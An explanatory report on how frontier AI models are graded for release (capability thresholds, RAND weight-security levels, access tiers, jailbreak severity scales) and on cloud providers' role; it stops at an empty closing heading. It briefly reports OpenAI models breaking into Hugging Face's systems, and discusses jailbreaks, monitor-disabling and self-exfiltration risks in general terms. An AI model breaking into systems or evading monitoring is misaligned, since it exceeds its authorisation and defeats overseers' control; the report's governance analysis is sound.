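# How frontier AI models are graded for release, and the part cloud providers play

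## What is graded when a frontier AI model is released?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a more exact definition when it admits members. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, whether on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. The Forum deliberately made the definition broad enough to include more than the single best system of the moment.

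Some abilities of frontier AI models are dangerous if misused. For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Developers, and sometimes governments, therefore grade a model before its release and for as long as it stays on sale. They grade four things: what the model can do that is dangerous, how well its owner guards the file that makes up the model, who may use which version, and how serious a reported bypass of its safeguards is. These grades are easy to confuse because each is a level or tier. Most of the schemes are recent and voluntary, and both scales for reported bypasses came out in 2026 as drafts for comment.

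### The basic terms

A model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights could use it without Anthropic's account checks or the filters that run outside the model. Anthropic therefore keeps the weights private and offers hosted access. The model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers reach it through an application programming interface (API), a set format for one program to send requests to another. A bank's software might send the model a suspicious email through the API and get back an opinion on it, without the bank holding the weights.

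Other developers choose open-weight release, publishing the weights for anyone to download. They then have no practical way to take the model back. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the safety company Gray Swan, says that a company deploying such a model on its own machines depends heavily on what the developer trained into it.

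Much of the grading in 2026 concerns cybersecurity, where most skills are dual use, meaning they help both defenders and attackers. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic gave the example of scanning a codebase for flaws that could let an intruder in. Defenders do this to repair the flaws, while attackers do it to choose a target. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a professional breaks into a client's system with permission. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign use covers everyday work such as debugging. In the high-risk group, the same request can come from a criminal or from a consultant under contract. Its wording seldom shows who is asking or with what authority,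 which is one reason developers grade users as well as models.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Developers build some into the model by training it to decline dangerous requests, such as a request for ransomware. Others work outside the model, including limits on access, later review of usage patterns, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the measures, and their known limitations, that the Forum's member companies use or study. It covers three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI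 systems that carry out AI research or improve themselves without human direction.

Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. To catch more of the harmful ones, Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that more people with innocent questions would be refused.

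A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. For example, a user might phrase a forbidden request so oddly that the safety classifier lets it through and the model answers. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a government or customer learns little from the discovery of a jailbreak alone and also needs to know how serious it is.

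### Four separate grades

Developers grade dangerous capabilities by testing for them. The Frontier Model Forum describes a frontier capability assessment as a procedure to determine whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety and security, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The developer compares the result with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. Twelve companies published such policies after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses all twelve against 65 criteria and notes that new laws increasingly build on the policies, although each company wrote its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026)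 says that every member company's policy names advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

A weight-security grade describes how well the developer protects the model's weights with locks, staff checks and network defences. It doesn't measure what the model can do. The best-known scale, from the US research organisation RAND, runs from SL1 to SL5 according to how strong an attacker the defences should withstand. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found weight security in eleven company policies and capability thresholds in nine.

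Access tiers sort users into groups that get different versions of a model. For example, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity work. A member of the public and a Glasswing partner may therefore get different answers to the same question about a software flaw.

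Jailbreak severity is a grade given to a single finding after the safeguards are in place. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published in July 2026, runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. The level depends first on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, so a jailbreak that only gets a model to point out a flaw every scanner detects is rated CJS-0. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) likened it to CVSS, the scoring system the security industry has long used for ordinary software flaws.

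| What receives the grade | Who grades it | What the grade decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's dangerous capabilities | The developer, and federal testers where the developer agrees | Which safeguards the model needs before release | A model reaches its developer's threshold for cyberattacks |
| The protection of its weights | The developer, or an outside assessor it invites | Whether the defences suit a model of that ability | RAND's levels SL1 to SL5 |
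| The users of each version | The developer, with cloud platforms and sometimes the government | Who gets the version with fewer safeguards | The public gets Fable 5, and selected defenders get Mythos 5 |
| A reported jailbreak | The developer that receives the report, on draft scales so far | How fast and how forcefully the developer responds | CJS-0 for a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools |

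The four grades are separate but they lean on one another. Access tiers are worth little if somebody steals the weights, since the thief can run the model without an account, and after an open-weight release there is nothing left to guard or to ration. A jailbreak matters more when the model underneath is more capable. With Fable 5 the link is especially close: a jailbreak broad enough to defeat all its safeguards would give an ordinary user something near to Mythos 5. (Anthropic had found no jailbreak of that breadth when Fable 5 returned to the market.)

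The testers' methods reflect the same division. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give federal evaluators a model with its safeguards reduced or removed so that the evaluators can thoroughly measure national-security capabilities. A jailbreak researcher, by contrast, needs the safeguards switched on. A model can get a poor result in the first kind of test and a good result in the second, so a claim that it "passed" is unclear unless it specifies which test.

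### Grades and government secrecy

None of these grades is a secrecy classification. The US government classifies a document as Secret or Top Secret to restrict who may read it, because disclosure could damage national security. A model that exceeds its developer's capability threshold can still be sold to the public if its safeguards meet the developer's policy. The classifiers that screen requests are also unrelated to secrecy.

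Some federal tests of AI models are classified. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, instructs several departments to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for signals intelligence, then decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". This designation does not make the model a state secret. The order also provides a voluntary route for developers to show such models to the government before releasing them to others, and states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

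### From the developer to the customer

A company can buy access to Fable 5 directly from Anthropic or through a cloud platform. Anthropic's own services include Claude.ai, a website for talking with the model, and the Claude Platform, which programmers reach through the API. On a cloud platform, a large computing company sells access to models, often to customers who already rent storage and computing power from it. Fable 5 is available on the platforms of all three big cloud providers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

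Whether customers reach a model through its developer or through a cloud platform affects who carries out the grading decisions. On a cloud platform, the provider runs the customer's account and may be better able than the developer to identify the customer. If the provider also runs the model on its own servers, it shares responsibility for protecting the weights. The two routes do not always open at the same time. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to the company's own services the next day, but it gave no date for the three cloud platforms and promised only to restore access as quickly as possible.

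Amazon, Microsoft and Google develop their own AI models as well as reselling those of other companies. METR lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) among the developers whose policies set capability thresholds. All three companies are also working with Anthropic on the scale for grading jailbreaks. Amazon's position is the most complicated because it sells Anthropic's models, has a safety policy for its own models, employs the researchers who reported a bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, and is helping to draft the scale developers would use to grade such a report.

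### The main bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its name has since changed. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported a presidential directive against federal use of the term "artificial intelligence", and by late November NIST was calling the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agreements and orders of mid-2026 use the older name. According to its current page, the unit's task is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, but its May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

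The Bureau of Industry and Security, also part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls, which restrict who can receive or use a technology. On 12 June 2026, the department applied these controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to suspend access to both models. The department lifted the controls 18 days later. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says no one had used such powers to restrict an AI model before (CNAS, 2026).

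The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to identify good safety practice, support research and share information about risks. It cannot approve or stop a release. Amazon and Meta had joined by June 2025, according to the Forum's *Membership*, so all three big cloud providers belong to it. Members must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their models' risks, show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

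## How do developers grade a model's dangerous capabilities?

Amazon grades its own models under its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Anthropic under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind under its Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft under its Frontier Governance Framework and OpenAI under its Preparedness Framework. Each company wrote its own policy. All five policies are based on capability thresholds, but the companies define the thresholds differently and attach different consequences to them.

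### From test results to a grade

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of its members' policies, developers typically make two decisions. They first decide whether a model has crossed an "enabling capability threshold", meaning it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm if they released it without further safeguards. If it has, they add safeguards and then decide whether the model is acceptable to release or to train further. For example, a model that could plan an attack on a power grid would cross the threshold, but might still be acceptable to release if its safeguards reliably kept customers from using that ability.

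The Forum found that every member's policy covers at least two of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Companies handle most other harms under their ordinary rules. The Forum considers thresholds most useful where a model adds to the danger from existing tools, where there is a credible path to severe harm, and where that harm could happen too fast to correct. Its example of severe economic damage is tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a higher figure, hundreds of billions of dollars, and also counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people as severe harm.

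Developers test for dangerous cyber abilities in several ways, which the Frontier Model Forum described in its February 2026 report on cyber risk. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must complete a set task in an isolated environment, such as breaking into a computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range simulates a whole network, and the model has to plan an attack in several stages. In a controlled trial, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary resources such as search engines, then compare the results. Security experts also probe models by hand. Developers often test a model before they add safeguards, to see the most it can do, then again afterwards and once more close to release.

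These tests have known weaknesses. A model may solve a capture-the-flag puzzle because its training data included the published solution. Cyber ranges have no defenders, so an attack that succeeds there might fail against a real company. Results also depend on the tools and instructions testers give the model, and developers have no common standard for these. The Forum recommends combining several tests but acknowledges that the field has not agreed on which combination of results would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

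Grading dangerous capabilities leaves a lot to judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

### The cyber thresholds side by side

The Forum's members broadly agree on what a cyber threshold should describe. Most of their policies describe a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or one that completes a whole attack without human help. Nearly every company also pays special attention to zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Several mention well-defended targets, because a model that can break into a bank is much more worrying than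 one that can only break into a neglected server.

The developers agree less on wording. Their policies set thresholds at help that is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers must decide for themselves how much help that is. The companies also have no shared definition of a well-defended target. The table lists the thresholds the Forum collected in January 2026 for Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. For Anthropic, it gives the position under the policy in effect from July.

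| Company | Level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | One threshold | Give a "moderately skilled actor" material help, beyond public research and tools, to discover new high-value flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | None since the rewrite of 2026 | The older policy described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
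| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Microsoft | High | Give a low-to-medium-skilled actor meaningful help with "highly disruptive or destructive cyber-attacks" |
| Microsoft | Critical | Give a low-skilled actor meaningful help to "identify and exploit major vulnerabilities", or let a well-resourced expert use novel strategies against hardened targets |
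| OpenAI | High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI | Critical | Develop zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

In this field, "uplift" means the help a model gives beyond what a person could already do. Microsoft also has two lower levels. Low covers models that can gather public information about threats but cannot meaningfully plan an attack, and Medium covers models that partly automate simple attacks such as phishing.

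Microsoft and OpenAI define Critical differently. Suppose a model can coach a beginner through finding and exploiting a major flaw in a company's software, but the beginner has to carry out each step. This model is Critical under Microsoft's definition, because it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help with major vulnerabilities, but not under OpenAI's, which requires the model to do the work by itself. Whether OpenAI would call it High depends on whether such coaching removes a bottleneck for attackers. Amazon would have to check whether the flaw was new, since its definition excludes help with known flaws. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much extra harm the coaching would lead to, which depends on the world's defences as well as on the model.

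The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model would help attackers. Amazon compares a model with other research and tools available to the public. If another developer published the weights of an equally capable model, Amazon's model would add less to what attackers already had and might fall below the threshold without changing. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. According to the Forum's 2025 survey, a fixed baseline is consistent but can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving baseline adapts to what others have released but may allow "risk creep", in which each release makes the next one look like a small addition.

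Comparing test scores instead of definitions wouldn't work either. In the Forum's partial list of public cyber tests, only OpenAI cites CVE-Bench, only Anthropic cites CyberGym and only Microsoft cites SecBench.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic have set out in detail who decides that a model has reached a threshold and what must follow.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

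If OpenAI grades a model High in cyber, it must have strong security controls, add safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before its staff use it on a large scale. The last requirement is there because a model this good at hacking might be able to disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to detect other dangers. The obligations for a Critical model begin during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

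Anthropic's policy has moved away from fixed levels of this kind. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains four thresholds. One is for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work, and another is for systems that could automate or dramatically speed up research, especially AI research. The other two concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

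None of the four is a cyber threshold, even though Anthropic's models were at the centre of the cybersecurity dispute of June 2026. Part of the Forum's cyber report, published on 13 February, is therefore out of date, because it lists a cyber threshold from a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced eleven days later. Anthropic's classifiers do restrict cyber requests to Fable 5, but not because the model crossed a cyber threshold in this policy.

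For a model at CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers, security controls, continual testing for jailbreaks and exemptions for trusted users. At CB-2, it promises to apply protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

Anthropic publishes its overall assessment in Risk Reports every three to six months, and publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the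 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

### GPT-6 Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI's two levels came into use for cyber within about six months of each other. On 5 February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cyber as a precaution. This was the first OpenAI launch to be treated that way, and later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also graded High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in a post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results.

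OpenAI acted before it had a firm finding. It tightened the security of Astra's weights and test environments, added automated monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions), and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new controls. The company was already under pressure because in July some of its other models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

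OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and continued, but a significant amount of other work with the model remained paused.

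On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the firm finding that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a restricted group. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistakenly interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

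Twenty-seven days therefore passed between the first warning and the release. It is hard to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework in that time. The framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and OpenAI had specified none when it published the framework in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, pointed out this omission. OpenAI defined stricter controls in August 2026, when Astra was already in development and some of its training was still running. OpenAI wrote the rule, and only OpenAI could settle when those controls met a Critical standard. If they met it from the day OpenAI adopted them, work that complied with them did not need to halt. If they met it later, all of Astra's development should have stopped until then.

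Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September and found that it had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. That grade is for chemical and biological weapons, while Astra's Critical grade, the highest on OpenAI's scale, is for cyberattacks. Because the grades cover different risks, they don't show which model is more dangerous overall or better at hacking. Anthropic's policy has no cyber grade to compare with OpenAI's.

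The two companies' biological thresholds also differ. A model that could carry out the full process of making a known, regulated biological agent without human help would be Critical under OpenAI's framework, but it would not reach CB-2, which Anthropic reserves for new weapons. For such a model, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic would have to maintain the protections it already applies at CB-1.

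### Can companies be trusted to grade themselves?

A company that grades its own model has a financial reason to grade it leniently. OpenAI still gave Astra, its new flagship, the worst grade available and delayed work on it before the evidence was complete. The more serious problem is that a company can change what a grade commits it to.

Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The original policy tied each level of capability to a set of protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. This commitment was never quite absolute in practice. Version 2.2, from May 2025, provided that if Anthropic could not implement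 the required safeguards immediately, it would reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the interim. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic responds that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

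The argument has some force for a long pause, but short ones are evidently possible. OpenAI paused parts of its training in August 2026 and again in September. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI also reported holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI took these steps with no guarantee that its competitors would do the same.

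Anthropic can still stop development whenever it sees fit, as version 3.1 of its policy made explicit. The current version also still commits it to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it must match them. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, defined in the policy as those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model that reached CB-2 without crossing that threshold would trigger neither commitment.

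The thresholds also change. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy clarified what counts as automating AI research. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. Its reason was that such a trend would not point to a runaway acceleration, and it published the change in a public log. The reasoning is defensible, and a company should be able to revise its policy as it learns. But Anthropic benefits from a threshold that is harder to reach, and nobody outside the company had to agree to the revision.

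On 18 August, two weeks before OpenAI graded Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, now that models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which did the assessments. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

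Both companies reply that outsiders and employees can check their work. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy of each Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. A full external review of a report's reasoning is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that matters for judging the risk.

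In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. These disclosures suggest that internal checks can find errors, at least when the company is willing to publish them.

OpenAI has gone further in giving outsiders access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 it signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to unreleased models, training data and staff. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,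 welcomes the choice of firms but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access for evaluators that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. These first assessments concern whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, so they won't establish whether OpenAI graded Astra correctly or whether its Critical standard was strict enough.

Both developers say they would prefer common rules. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is adequate. Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. They argued that common standards would keep cautious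 companies from falling behind less cautious ones, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Their proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

Shared thresholds would need a shared measure, and OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

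## How is the protection of model weights graded?

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the developer's account checks, access tiers and filters that run outside the model. The stolen weights still include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief may be able to remove it, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

Running a stolen model costs very little compared with making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced the five security levels, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights. A developer can't undo the theft the way it can correct a faulty classifier. RAND counted one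 known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, then defined each security level by the class of attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop. RAND assigned each security measure to a level by identifying the weakest class of attacker that could realistically use the method the measure blocks. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

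| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
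| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The same intelligence agency can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. The two levels differ in how much it is willing to spend on one target. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations could each carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year.

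The hardware limit at SL4 relies on the size of the weights. A model's answers to customers are mostly short text, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. If a device let only one megabyte leave per second, a single terabyte would take more than 11 days to copy, which would give the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate use.

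The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed widely about the two highest levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Implementing everything on the SL4 list would therefore give a company less assurance of stopping the attackers that level is meant to stop than implementing everything on the SL2 list would.

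A security level applies to every place where the weights are kept. If a company guards its main servers to SL4 but leaves a copy on a poorly protected research machine, a thief can take that copy. Guarding the weights also doesn't prevent distillation, one of the 38 attack methods RAND lists, in which an attacker uses ordinary access to train another model on the original's answers. Secret research methods can leak too, through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting them.

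Each RAND level has a goal, the attacker to be stopped, and a benchmark, a list of measures thought necessary to stop that attacker. RAND offers the benchmarks for information only and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that claims SL3 might mean that it has installed the listed measures, or only that it believes its own measures would stop the same attackers. An outsider could verify the first claim by checking each measure, but would have to attempt a break-in to test the second.

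### What developers commit to

Google DeepMind has adopted RAND's goals but not its lists of measures. Version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, recommends a security level for each capability threshold.

| Capability threshold | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | SL2+ | The people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
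| Help with cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation probably make costlier security unnecessary |
| Harmful manipulation | SL2+ | The harm would develop slowly enough for society to respond |
| Substantial acceleration of AI progress | SL3 | A thief could use the model to build stronger ones, though the speed-up would come from whole systems, not the weights alone |
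| Full automation of AI research teams | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous abilities |

SL2+ is Google DeepMind's addition to RAND's security levels. It builds on RAND's SL2 with measures such as background checks and a round-the-clock response team, which protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop much the same people, but Google DeepMind ranks SL2+ below SL3. Google DeepMind's version of SL3 may add barriers that stop any one person from reaching the weights alone.

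The recommendation for cyber capabilities is the hardest to accept. Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states may want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, yet it recommends a security level not designed to stop them from stealing it. Its argument depends on defenders using AI to fix their systems before a thief can do much damage. A large software company may manage this, but a hospital running old equipment could take months to install a fix.

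Google DeepMind can also approve a model whose security falls short of the recommended level. It may decide that the protection is adequate because it matches what other companies give similar models, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It argues that strong security at one company does society little good if others leave equally capable models exposed. It also says its actual security may often exceed the recommendations. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes SL2+ but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability.

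Anthropic and OpenAI tie security to their own labels, such as ASL-3 and High. These labels don't correspond to RAND's numbers, so a customer would have to compare the attackers that each company has in mind. A policy can be among the eleven in which METR found weight security without using RAND's scale. METR's sample framework includes example wording that commits directly to the scale by requiring security that meets at least the goals of RAND's SL3.

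### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most advanced models can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter requires each company that signs to write down a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop, but it doesn't set a RAND level. The goal has to cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects.

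Outsiders and insiders of this kind are roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3. The list doesn't name states, so a company must defend against them only if it expects them to attack. If its model is the best in the world at hacking, the company would find it hard to argue that states won't try to steal it.

The code also lists specific measures. Signatories must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and limit how many people have direct access. They must also check the background of anyone who might gain access, and isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but it must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The report must also explain how far the company's security matches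 international standards or other guidance, and the code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example.

The security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. It also means that each stronger open-weight release can free some closed models from the duties, even if those models haven't changed.

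### Work towards SL5

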